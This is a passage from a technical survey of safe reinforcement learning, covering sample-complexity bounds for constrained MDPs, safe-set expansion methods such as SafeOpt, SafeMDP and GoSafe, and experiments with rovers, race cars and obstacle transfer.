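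Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those in which the baseline policy had trained. On all five, it stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and got at least as much reward as any other algorithm that also did so. All the algorithms started from the same baseline policy, which makes the comparison fairer. The researchers also trained a small remote-controlled race car on a real track, where it had to reach a goal behind three tires. In five repetitions, the car finished with about twice the reward of its baseline policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

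This is the best evidence here that a robot can learn a better policy without first breaking the limit. But the safety came from knowledge the robot had before training. The car's baseline policy came from a physics simulator, and a baseline in another experiment came from two million recorded steps. The guarantee also requires the baseline policy to be safe in every environment that is plausible under the initial model. A designer without such a policy would have to obtain one, and a count of violations during SOOPER's training would not include any accidents that happened while obtaining it.

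### When a restriction helps

Ray and colleagues suggested in 2019 that constraints might speed up learning by narrowing the search. Several later papers report that a restriction improved performance, but they compare different things.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) studies a *safety filter*, which checks each action and replaces unsafe ones with the closest safe action. Designers often add a filter only after training. The paper reports that also using it during training eliminated violations, reduced the experience needed and improved final performance. It measured performance with the filter on. This puts an agent that never trained with the filter at a disadvantage, because it may keep choosing actions that the filter changes. The result is a good reason to train with a filter if the agent will have to use it anyway, but it doesn't show that a filtered agent learns better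 than one that trains and operates without a filter.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train with a filter that keeps it in the safe set and still reach the best policy the constraint allows. The proof does not establish how long learning takes, and a filter that also blocks safe actions could still exclude the best policy.

Safety layers and recovery policies work in a similar way. The safety layers in GUARD either move an action to the nearest one whose predicted cost is acceptable or adjust it step by step to reduce its predicted cost. A recovery policy is a second policy, trained to reduce cost, that takes control when danger is near. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) compares both approaches with Lagrangian methods under the same cost limit of 0.1. It finds that Lagrangian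 methods are very sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, while its own safety layer works about equally well with any sufficiently large penalty. A comparison at one learning rate could therefore understate how well Lagrangian methods can perform, even under the same cost limit.

Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. Their method adds guidance to a standard Lagrangian algorithm. When the predicted cost of an action is too high, the algorithm samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted violation, and trains the policy toward it. The robot still carries out its original action, so the guidance affects only what it learns. On a task where a two-legged robot walks under a speed limit, adding the guidance raised the return from 921 to 2,831 and lowered the cost from 27 to 1.5, with the same learner, limit and number of steps. The researchers suggest that a policy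 that stops crossing the limit spends more time learning which safe behavior earns the most reward.

Here a stronger push toward safety improved learning, but only compared with a constrained method that was performing badly. The comparison did not include unconstrained SAC. Testing the 2019 conjecture would require tuning constrained and unconstrained versions of the same learner equally well, then measuring how much experience each needs to reach the same return.

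The tests of P3O's penalty change only how quickly the restriction takes hold, so they come fairly close to isolating its effect. On Push, applying the restriction faster lowered the final return by more than half. On Reach, raising the growth rate from 10% to 30% increased the return from 31 to 68. Each figure comes from only three runs, and other changes to the penalty on Reach had erratic effects, so that gain may be due to chance. The loss on Push is more convincing, since the return fell steadily as the restriction was applied faster.

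## How much extra experience safe exploration needs in theory

Theorists study how much a constraint has to slow learning by asking how many episodes even the best algorithm would need. Experiments cannot settle this, because a setting unrelated to safety can change the results more than the limit does. The number of episodes depends mainly on how exactly the robot has to meet the limit and how far below the limit the safest available policy stays.

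### Counting episodes

*Sample complexity* is the amount of experience an algorithm needs to guarantee, with high probability, a policy close to the best one. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy's average return may be up to ε below the constrained optimum, and its average cost may be up to ε above the limit. Under *strict feasibility*, the return may still fall short by up to ε, but the average cost may not exceed the limit.

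Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study a robot that can gather data only by running episodes. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs this many:

relaxed feasibility: SAH³ / ε²

strict feasibility: SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the number of steps in an episode. The reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, so each totals between 0 and H over an episode. The safety margin, ζ, is the cost limit minus the average cost of the safest policy.

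Without any constraint, the hardest problems also take about SAH³/ε² episodes, and no algorithm can improve on that. The constraint therefore adds almost no episodes if small violations are acceptable. Exact compliance multiplies the number of episodes by (H/ζ)². The table applies these formulas to a grid of 100 cells with four actions, 100 steps per episode and an ε of 5.

| Requirement | Safety margin | Episodes | Multiple of the unconstrained number |
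|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, or relaxed feasibility | Any | 16 million | 1 |
| Strict feasibility | 50 | 64 million | 4 |
| Strict feasibility | 10 | 1.6 billion | 100 |

The ratios are more informative than these totals, which are huge for such a small grid because they cover even the hardest environments of that size, including ones where actions have random effects that change from step to step.

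Cost cannot be negative, so the safety margin ζ can never exceed the limit, and a strict limit always means a small margin. With Safety Gym's limit of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, (H/ζ)² would be at least 1,600. The formula does not apply there directly, because Safety Gym has infinitely many states. Ordinary navigation also seems far easier than the worst case. On a similar task, experimenters cut the limit from 25 to 5, which multiplies (H/ζ)² by 25 if the safest policy there has no cost. With the same amount of training, the TD3 agent lost only 5% of its return.

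### Why an exact limit takes more data

A robot can only estimate its average cost, so it has to aim somewhat below the limit to be sure of meeting it, which reduces its return. Suppose the best permitted policy has an average cost exactly at the limit, and the robot uses the safest policy instead in 5% of episodes. The average cost falls by 5% of the safety margin, and the average return falls by at most 5% of H, which is 5 points in a 100-step episode.

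If the robot can lose up to 5 points, its buffer can therefore be 2.5 units of cost when the margin is 50, but only 0.5 when the margin is 10. Relaxed feasibility would have allowed a cost error of 5, so strict feasibility requires cost estimates that are twice as accurate with the larger margin and 10 times as accurate with the smaller one. Because estimation error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, the robot needs 4 times as much data with the larger margin and 100 times as much with the smaller one.

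H/ζ is also the largest value the Lagrange multiplier can take at the optimum. When the margin ζ is small, the multiplier can be large, so a small error in estimating cost can greatly reduce return.

This argument explains why the extra data are enough. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proved that they are also necessary, using a family of problems that differ only in how likely certain actions are to keep the agent where it is. A tiny error in estimating one of these probabilities can make the best policy seem to break the limit, and an algorithm that wrongly rejects this policy loses return out of proportion to the error. To tell the problems apart, any algorithm needs at least about SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples. These problems discount later rewards instead of ending after H steps, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H.

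The learner in that proof has a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot that has to run real episodes needs at least as much data in the worst case, because the simulator could generate the same episodes. Better algorithms therefore will not remove the factor of 1/ζ² from the worst case.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found the same difference between strict and relaxed feasibility in tasks that run indefinitely and are judged by long-run average reward. Strict feasibility again introduces an unavoidable factor of 1/ζ², which is absent from their bound for relaxed feasibility.

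Additional constraints may widen the gap between the relaxed and strict bounds. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives a relaxed bound that grows in proportion to the number of constraints and a strict bound that grows in proportion to its cube. Going from one constraint to four would therefore multiply them by 4 and 64. These figures describe one algorithm, and nobody has shown that they are necessary. The relaxed figure is probably too high, since Buckley and colleagues cite an earlier method whose data needs grow only logarithmically with the number of constraints, although it needs more data per state.

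### A safe final policy does not require a safe search

Strict feasibility applies only to the policy the algorithm returns. The robot in the 2026 result explores using deliberately low cost estimates, so it may break the limit while learning. The measure of violation also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, so a policy 20 units over the limit and another 20 units under it add up to zero.

Even the returned policy is guaranteed to meet the limit only on average. At the start of each episode, it randomly picks one of the policies used during training and follows it to the end, and some of those policies may exceed the limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) therefore does not count zero violation on average as safe exploration.

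Guarantees on return can be much weaker when safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. The algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps the sum of all constraint violations almost constant, however long training lasts. But the total return it gives up over T episodes can grow as fast as T^(5/6), compared with √T for the best unconstrained algorithms. Ignoring constants, the average loss per episode after a million episodes is at most 0.1 for this algorithm and 0.001 for the unconstrained ones. A better algorithm might close some of this gap.

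To avoid violations from the first episode onward, the robot needs some prior knowledge. The usual method, which ActSafe also uses, combines optimistic exploration with pessimistic estimates of cost. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that these estimates may rule out every policy early in training. The robot can follow a safe baseline policy until the estimates allow others.

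### Exploring safely without a reward

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) combines this requirement with *reward-free exploration*. The robot explores without any reward, and every policy it runs must meet a cost limit. Someone then gives it a reward and possibly a new constraint, and it must find a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data. Restricting exploration should be especially harmful here, because any part of the room might matter for a later reward.

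Their method, SWEET, scales rewards and costs so that the total of each in an episode is at most 1. The robot knows what every action costs in every state, but not where the actions lead. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the **baseline policy** and records which state follows each action.
2. From these records, it builds a model of the environment and calculates an **uncertainty bound** for every policy. This is the largest possible error in the model's prediction of that policy's total reward or cost. It shrinks as the robot gathers more data about the states and actions that the policy visits.
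3. It forms a **safe policy set**. At first, the set contains only the baseline. Once the model predicts the baseline's cost accurately enough, the set expands to every policy whose predicted cost plus uncertainty is within the limit.
4. It runs the policy in the set with the highest uncertainty, updates the model and repeats. It **stops** when even the most uncertain policy in the set has an uncertainty below a chosen threshold.

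Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the baseline's cost is 0.1. In the version for finite state spaces, the set expands when the baseline's predicted cost plus uncertainty falls below 0.2, halfway between its true cost and the limit. A policy with a predicted cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.08 then qualifies because the sum, 0.28, is below the limit, while a policy with a predicted cost of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3 is excluded because its sum is 0.4.

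Once the robot is given the reward, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost plus uncertainty is within the new limit.

### Why rare visits are enough

The stopping rule checks only policies in the safe set, but a later reward may require a policy outside it. The robot therefore has to know about policies that it was not allowed to run regularly. The proof shows that it does, because it can run them occasionally.

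Suppose a risky policy has a predicted cost of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.4, for a total of 1.1. The robot isn't allowed to run this policy in every episode, but it can toss a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the risky policy and the baseline. This mixture also counts as a policy, as in the proof that the duality gap is zero.

The mixture's predicted cost is the weighted average of the two predicted costs. Its uncertainty is at least the weighted average of the two uncertainties, because the uncertainty bound is concave. In the version for finite state spaces, the bound is proportional to the square root of a total that depends on how often the policy visits poorly known states. A square root rises fastest near zero, so mixing in even a small share of the risky policy adds a good part of that policy's uncertainty.

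This example assumes that the baseline's own uncertainty is close to zero, so its sum is 0.1. If the sum rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 1.1, it reaches the limit of 0.3 at a share of 20%, where the uncertainty is 20% of 0.4, or 0.08. If the true uncertainty rises faster than a straight line, it reaches 0.08 at a smaller share, where the predicted cost is also lower. Either way, the safe set contains a mixture with an uncertainty of at least 0.08, so the robot has to continue exploring if the stopping threshold is lower than that.

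By the same reasoning in reverse, once every policy in the safe set has an uncertainty of at most the threshold, every policy of any kind has an uncertainty of at most the threshold divided by the permitted share. With a share of 20%, the robot can guarantee any accuracy by making the threshold five times as strict. This takes about 25 times as much data, because the error again shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

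Huang and colleagues then repeat the argument with the safest policy in place of the baseline, which leaves more room below the limit and so permits a larger share of risky behavior. The main part of their bound therefore depends on the safety margin of the problem rather than the quality of the baseline.

An average limit therefore doesn't rule out visits to any region, but only makes them rarer. The proof would not hold under a constraint that forbids even rare visits.

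Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the coin toss directly. Before each episode, their algorithm calculates a pessimistic estimate of a new policy's cost, then gives the baseline enough probability to keep the average cost within the limit. If the limit is 25, the baseline's cost is 5 and the new policy's cost could be as high as 45, it runs each with a probability of 50%. In the first episode, the algorithm assumes that a random policy could be unsafe at every step. With 1,000 steps, it runs the baseline with a probability of 98% and the random policy with 2%.

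The paper describes this as zero violation in every episode, which is true of the expected cost averaged over both outcomes of the coin toss. If the toss selects the new policy, the robot follows it to the end of the episode, and the expected cost may be 45.

SOOPER, the algorithm that stayed safe on the real race car, can switch to its baseline during an episode instead. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit whether or not the robot switches. If it switches, the check it made one step earlier already allowed for the baseline's remaining cost. If it never switches, its accumulated cost passed the check at every step. The robot can therefore try something new in every episode, provided it can still switch to the baseline without exceeding the limit.

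### How much is "nearly no additional"?

To compare SWEET's bounds, let Δ be the safety margin as a share of the largest possible cost, which corresponds to ζ/H in the earlier formulas. Let κ be the distance between the baseline's cost and the limit on the same scale, and let Δₘᵢₙ be the smallest safety margin under any constraint, during exploration or afterwards. Here ε is also a share of the largest possible return. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most:

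no constraint: HS²A / ε²

constraint during exploration only: (HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

a different constraint afterwards: (HS²A / Δ²) × (1/(ε²Δₘᵢₙ²) + 1/κ²)

The claim in the title is correct in one sense, because the safety requirement does not change how the number of episodes grows with the number of states, the number of actions or the episode length. For small ε, that number still grows as 1/ε². But Huang and colleagues treat 1/Δ² as a constant factor, and it can be very large. The next table assumes ε = 0.05, a baseline halfway between the safest policy and the limit, and the same margin for both constraints.

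| Safety margin Δ | Multiple with a constraint during exploration only | Multiple with a different constraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.025 | 27,000 | 2.6 million |

A margin of 0.5 requires a limit of at least half the largest possible cost. In Safety Gym, that would let the robot act unsafely in half of all steps. Safety Gym's actual limit allows a margin of at most 0.025. "Nearly no additional" is therefore a fair description only when the limit is high.

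The last column is much higher because the old and new constraints differ. A policy that meets the new limit may depend on behavior that the old limit made rare, and the robot has to predict the new cost accurately enough to leave only a small buffer. The bound therefore contains the margin to the fourth power when both margins are equal.

These are upper bounds, so the true requirement could be lower. Vaswani and colleagues' result implies that at least one factor of 1/Δ² is unavoidable if the final policy must meet its limit exactly. It is unclear whether the other factor is necessary. Li and colleagues also get a fourth power for an algorithm that explores once and then plans for any preference between several rewards. Their bound uses the baseline's margin, so halving that margin multiplies the bound on exploration by 16.

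The baseline's quality matters less in SWEET, at least for finite state spaces, because the 1/κ² term does not grow as the required accuracy increases. When the constraint applies only during exploration and ε is 0.05, a κ of 0.1 adds 25% to the number of episodes. But a baseline that is only barely safe, with a κ of 0.01, multiplies the number of episodes by 26.

For very large state spaces, Huang and colleagues give a second version that learns a compact description of the states. It takes some random actions in every episode, and the baseline's margin determines how often it can do so safely. As a result, 1/κ² multiplies the main part of the bound instead of being a separate term. When κ is 0.05, this factor is 400.

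Like SOOPER's, these figures leave out the experience needed to obtain a baseline. Huang and colleagues suggest getting one by imitating an expert, or by training a policy to reduce its cost until it is safe.

Li and colleagues consider robots with less prior knowledge. If the robot has a safe policy but doesn't know that policy's cost, it can run the policy without any violation until it has measured the cost well enough. With 1,000-step episodes, one constraint, a true margin of 20 and 95% confidence over a million episodes, their stopping rule requires running only the safe policy for about 200,000 episodes. If the robot has no safe policy, it first has to learn one and breaks the limit while doing so, but the total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on how long training lasts. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) also accepts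 small violations during reward-free exploration.

### When a constraint makes learning easier

All the bounds so far describe worst cases, in which a constraint can only increase the data required. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) show in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* that a constraint can also make the reward easier to learn in some problems. They limit the average cost of each decision and exclude any action that might lead to a state with no safe way to continue.

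Suppose one route to the goal crosses a wet floor, where the robot slides left or right at random and earns a different return each time. It has to cross many times to estimate the average return. If the constraint excludes the wet floor and each remaining route gives the same return every time, the robot can learn a route's return from a single trip. When the return of every safe policy is fixed like this, the total return lost during learning grows much more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes.

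The robot still has to find out which actions are unsafe. It needs many attempts to rule out an action whose average cost is only slightly above the limit, or one that rarely leads to a dead end. Zuo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions or the difficulty caused by the randomness of safe returns. Their algorithm needs no baseline policy, but the robot breaks the limit while it learns where the limit applies. The 2019 conjecture that constraints speed up learning by narrowing the search therefore holds most clearly when the robot knows the unsafe actions in advance.

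## When hard constraints put regions out of reach

A limit on average cost only makes visits to a risky region rarer, but a hard constraint forbids ever entering an unsafe state. The robot may enter a state only if it already knows the state is safe, and it has to learn this without entering the state. It may therefore never be able to enter some safe states, however long it trains.

### Always being able to get home

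A designer can define safety without listing the dangerous states, by requiring that a robot be able to undo its actions. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a skier who avoids a valley with no lift back up. In their version, someone may recall the robot at a random moment, and it must then be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%. They don't require certainty because in most environments some very unlikely run of events could break the robot.

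The robot has to estimate this probability from incomplete knowledge and can easily get it wrong. Suppose the only way home leads through a door that is either unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. If the robot averages the two cases, it gives each push a 50% chance of opening the door and expects to get through after a few tries. Its real chance is 50% however often it pushes, because a locked door stays locked. Or suppose one of two doors leads home and the other leads to a pit, and the robot can't tell them apart. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single plan for getting home that succeeds often enough across all the environments the robot considers possible.

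They prove that even deciding whether a policy of this kind exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm checks a simpler, stricter condition. In one grid example, a move leaves an 80% chance of return, but the algorithm counts the 20% chance of failure twice and treats the move as 60% safe. If the designer required a 70% chance of return, the algorithm would rule out the move even though the original rule allows it.

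They also simulated a rover exploring 2 square kilometers of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps and measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon drove into a crater and got stuck. Among the restricted rovers, though, those with stricter requirements learned less. Raising the required chance from 70% to 98% cut the information gathered by 79%, and at 100% the rover could not explore at all. A rover that planned with the average of its possible maps did as badly as the unrestricted one, even with a 98% requirement.

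Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a definition of safety, because requiring it would rule out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. A rover near the end of its mission might do best to drive into a crater and send back data from the bottom. A robot that can push a box but not pull it can't get the box back out of a corner, but its owner may want the box left there.

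A reversibility rule can also permit too much, depending on what the designer counts as part of the starting state. If the state includes the vases, the robot can never return to it after breaking one. But if only the robot's own position counts, the robot can break every vase and still satisfy the rule by returning to where it started.

### Growing a safe set

Another approach is to give the robot a safety measurement and a threshold, and let it work outward from options already known to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this. SafeOpt looks for the best of a set of options, such as stimulation patterns for a patient with a spinal cord injury. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of how good an option is, and the algorithm must not try any option whose true value is below a threshold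 h.

SafeOpt works as follows:

1. It starts from a **safe set** containing at least one option that the designer knows to be safe.
2. It assumes **smoothness**: the value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between options. L is called the *Lipschitz constant*, and the designer has to supply it.
3. It fits a *Gaussian process* to the measurements. This is a statistical model that expects similar options to have similar values, and it gives **confidence bounds**, a lower and an upper limit on each option's likely value.
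4. It **expands** the set. A new option counts as safe if some option already in the set has a lower bound of at least h plus L times the distance between the two.
5. It picks out the safe options that might be the best and those that might help to expand the set, **tries** the most uncertain of them, and repeats.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds a safe one close to the best in the *reachable* safe set. This set contains every option the algorithm can certify as safe by repeating the expansion step, given how accurately it can measure. They state that no safe algorithm can be expected to find the best option overall, because it may lie outside that set.

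### A better setting that the robot never finds

Suppose a robot carries a vase on a tray whose suspension has eleven stiffness settings. The goal is the steadiest ride, and the vase falls if steadiness drops below 2. Around setting 6, the tray vibrates in time with the wheels.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

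Steadiness never changes by more than 1 between neighboring settings, so L is 1. Only setting 1 is known to be safe. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the robot's measurements are exact.

| Setting tried | Steadiness | How far away the robot can certify | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.6 settings | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 settings | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.1 settings | 0 to 5 |
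| 5 | 2.2 | 0.2 settings | 0 to 5 |

Trying settings 0 and 3 adds nothing, so the search ends here. The robot settles on setting 2, with a steadiness of 4.0, and never learns that setting 10 is safe and reaches 5.0. More trials would not help, because any measurement that certified setting 7 from below would also certify setting 6, which is closer but unsafe. With several adjustable settings instead of one, the robot might find a safe way around the gap, but here there is none.

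The robot misses the steadiest setting only because it can't reach it from where it started. The setting itself is safe, so the rule against dropping the vase doesn't exclude it, and a robot that started at setting 9 would have found it.

It also depends on the designer's estimate of L. If the designer sets L at 1.5 to be careful, the robot can't certify setting 5. At 2, it can't certify anything beyond setting 1. But if the designer sets L at 0.5, the robot certifies setting 6 after trying setting 2, and it drops the vase. Measurement error works like a larger L. If the robot can measure steadiness only to within 0.2, it can no longer certify setting 5 from its reading at setting 4.

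### Safe to enter and safe to leave

SafeOpt can try any certified option at any time, but a rover has to drive to each new place. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions. The rover must be able to reach a new state from its current safe set, and then get back to that set through certified states. These conditions exclude a flat plateau ringed by steep slopes, which the rover can't reach safely, and a crater that it could enter by a gentle slope but not leave.

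Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that where each of the rover's actions leads is known in advance and that only which moves are safe has to be learned. They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm explores the whole safely reachable region, to within its measurement accuracy, without making an unsafe move. As with SafeOpt, the proof does not cover anything outside that region.

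They tested it on a map of Mars, 120 by 70 meters, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The versions they compared differed mainly in which conditions they enforced:

- With all the conditions, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater.
- Without the return condition, it never tried to climb a steep slope, but it quickly reached a place with no safe way on.
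- Without the limit on slopes, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.
- Without the preference for measurements that might expand the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

In these tests the rover used narrower confidence bounds than the proof requires. Turchetta and colleagues chose them because a guarantee over many steps makes the rover very cautious. Each step beyond the known region uses up some of the permitted probability of failure. With the full guarantee, the rover would probably have left more of the map unexplored.

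### Crossing the gap

In SafeOpt, a robot can't change its chosen setting during a trial. In practice, a robot can often monitor a trial and stop it before anything breaks. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this ability to look for safe policies that SafeOpt can't reach.

Their algorithm starts with ordinary SafeOpt steps. When these stop producing anything new, it tries its safe policies from different starting states to learn which states each policy can recover from. It tries policies it has not certified only after this step. If the robot reaches the edge of the states it knows how to recover from, it switches to a backup policy that is safe from there. The algorithm learns the recovery states first because a robot that knew only a few would have to interrupt most of its trials. If a trial reveals a new group of safe policies, the algorithm explores that group in the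 same way.

The robot with the tray could switch to setting 9 while driving and watch the vase. If the vase tilted almost as far as the robot knew it could correct, the robot would go back to setting 2. At setting 9 the vase wouldn't tilt that far, so the robot would complete the trial and then work its way to setting 10.

This method needs a vase that tilts gradually, sensors that register the tilt, and a backup that works from every state where the robot might need it. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions about the system, their algorithm finds the best safe policy overall, and they tested it on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm. But the robot can complete a trial only if it stays in states with a known backup. If the best policy passes through other states, the robot interrupts it every time, so it never learns how well that policy performs.

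GoSafe can therefore move between disconnected sets of safe policies, but it can't cross unsafe ground to reach a separate safe place. If the only way onto a plateau is up a slope that might tip the rover over, a backup policy doesn't get the rover to the top. Yang and colleagues note that exploration normally grows outward from one region, and that getting into a separate safe region would mean starting again inside it. Someone could carry the rover to the plateau, but they would already have to know that it is safe there.

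The designer could instead relax the rule slightly. Baumann and colleagues mention an earlier method that lets the robot leave the known safe area but sets a limit in advance on the number of failures. If the designer had allowed one broken vase, the robot could have tried setting 9, and no vase would have broken.

### How prior knowledge sets the boundary

In these examples the robot knew what its actions did and had to learn what was safe. Yang and colleagues study the reverse case, where the robot knows which states are forbidden but not exactly where its actions lead. For each action, it lists every next state that is still possible, and it takes the action only if it could stay safe from all of them. Here L limits how much outcomes can differ between similar states and actions, so data from inside the feasible zone shorten the lists for actions outside it. The zone grows until it reaches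 what they call an *equilibrium*, where neither the zone nor the model can improve unless the other does.

Yang and colleagues measured how much of the largest possible zone the agent found in three simulated tasks. It never broke a constraint in any of them. In one task, the double integrator, the agent speeds up or slows down a point. In another, a unicycle has to steer around an obstacle.

| Task | What the robot assumed or knew | Share of the largest safe zone found |
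|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | L = 1.73, the true value | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 1.90 | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 2.00 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | L = 1.73, but exact knowledge of a smaller starting area | 0.44% |
| Pendulum | Standard settings | 52% |
| Pendulum | Less accurate initial model | 10% |
| Unicycle | Standard settings | 96% |

Overestimating L by 10% didn't reduce the area the robot explored, but overestimating it by 16% eliminated almost all of it. The change is abrupt because each expansion depends on data from the one before, so a robot that can't make an early expansion never gets the data it needs for later ones. The same thing happened to the robot with the tray when L went from 1.5 to 2.

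Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until the robot can explore a reasonable area, but never below the true value. This is hard to follow when the true value is unknown. They suggest estimating it from recorded data, although the steepest change may lie in a region where nobody has collected any.

The pendulum result may mean that safe exploration can't reach some of the safe zone, or that the algorithm missed part of it. Finding every state that the data rule out is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues use a faster method that leaves some impossible states on the lists. Part of the missing 48% may therefore be due to limited computing power.

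### Checking a policy against many possible models

Infinitely many models can fit a robot's data, so it can't check them all. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite number of these models at random and accept a policy only if its predicted cost is at least slightly below the limit in every one. If one or more of the sampled models is close enough to the truth, the policy is safe in reality.

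The proof can require a very large number of models. Suppose that a random model has a 20% chance of being close to the truth in any one dimension of the robot's state. It has a 0.16% chance of being close in four dimensions at once, so about 1,900 models are needed for a 95% chance that at least one is close in all four. Eight dimensions require about 1.2 million models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover the smaller number.

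Their method limits average cost per episode and doesn't forbid any state, but its guarantee has the same kind of gap as SafeOpt's. The final policy is guaranteed to be close to the best only among policies that the robot could reach from a safe starting policy through gradual changes, staying slightly below the cost limit throughout. Separate groups of safe policies can exist here because the policies are deterministic. If the robot could choose at random, at the start of each episode, between a safe policy from one group and a safe policy from another, its average cost would stay within the limit whatever the probabilities.

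A large buffer below the limit can itself separate two groups of policies if the only policies connecting them barely meet the limit. A smaller buffer can leave them connected, and the robot can use a smaller buffer when it checks more models. More computing power can therefore give the robot access to better policies.

In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average model made the same mistake as the robot at the locked door and broke the limit in both tasks. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car, which improved on its initial policy and stayed safe in three runs. The car used a group of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process in the proof, so the evidence for its safety is only experimental.

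### The price of faster calculations

Gaussian processes are slow with large amounts of data because the time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as many measurements take about 1,000 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The algorithm keeps running totals for each cell of a map. A new measurement changes only the totals of cells within a fixed radius, so an update takes the same time however much data the robot has.

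On Martian terrain, the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. The faster method made no unsafe moves, and the slower method made one. But the faster method needs more measurements, and a real rover has to drive to take each one, which could easily take longer than the computing time saved.

Averaging over neighboring cells also introduces an error that more data can't remove, so the confidence bounds have to allow for an error of L times the radius. If the robot with the tray averaged over a radius of one setting, the allowance would be 1 point. Its reading of 3.6 at setting 1 would then guarantee a steadiness of only 2.6 there and 1.6 at the neighboring settings, so the robot could never leave setting 1. A smaller radius reduces the error, but each measurement then covers fewer cells, so the robot has to take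 more measurements.

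## Evidence from curricula, transfer and changing tasks

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from agents with fixed rules and a single fixed task, like the robot with the tray. A smaller group of experiments changes the task, the surroundings or the rules during training. In several of them, the loss from a restriction depends heavily on when it applies and what the agent has already learned by then.

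### Two tests and a conjecture

When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, they proposed two tests of transfer. The first keeps the task the same but changes the safety rules, to measure how quickly the agent adapts. Researchers could run this test by moving an agent from Level 1 of a task to Level 2. The second changes the task under the same rules, which risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a neural network on a new objective overwrites what it learned before, including cautious behavior.

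Their conjecture that a learned constraint transfers better than a learned reward is about the functions that score behavior, not about the agent's policy. A constraint can transfer perfectly to a new task while the policy still violates it. For example, a robot that has learned to carry boxes around vases may knock over several with its broom while learning to sweep around them, even though the cost function counts every one correctly.

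The Lagrange multiplier may not transfer either, since its right value depends on the scale of the reward. On a task that gives more reward for the same risk, the robot will exceed the limit until the multiplier has risen enough.

### The same rule with new obstacles

In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) kept the task and the cost rule the same and changed only the obstacles. A robot with a depth camera earns reward for moving down a cluttered hallway and incurs a cost for touching any obstacle. It first trains among walls, then faces either poles or simulated people whose movements were recorded from real people. The cost limit works out to 10 per 1,000-step episode.

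| Robot and obstacles | Trained there from the start | Transferred, no further training |
|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | Return 1,090, cost 0.4 | Return 756, cost 1,000 |
| Point, people | Return 1,040, cost 16 | Return 935, cost 5.5 |
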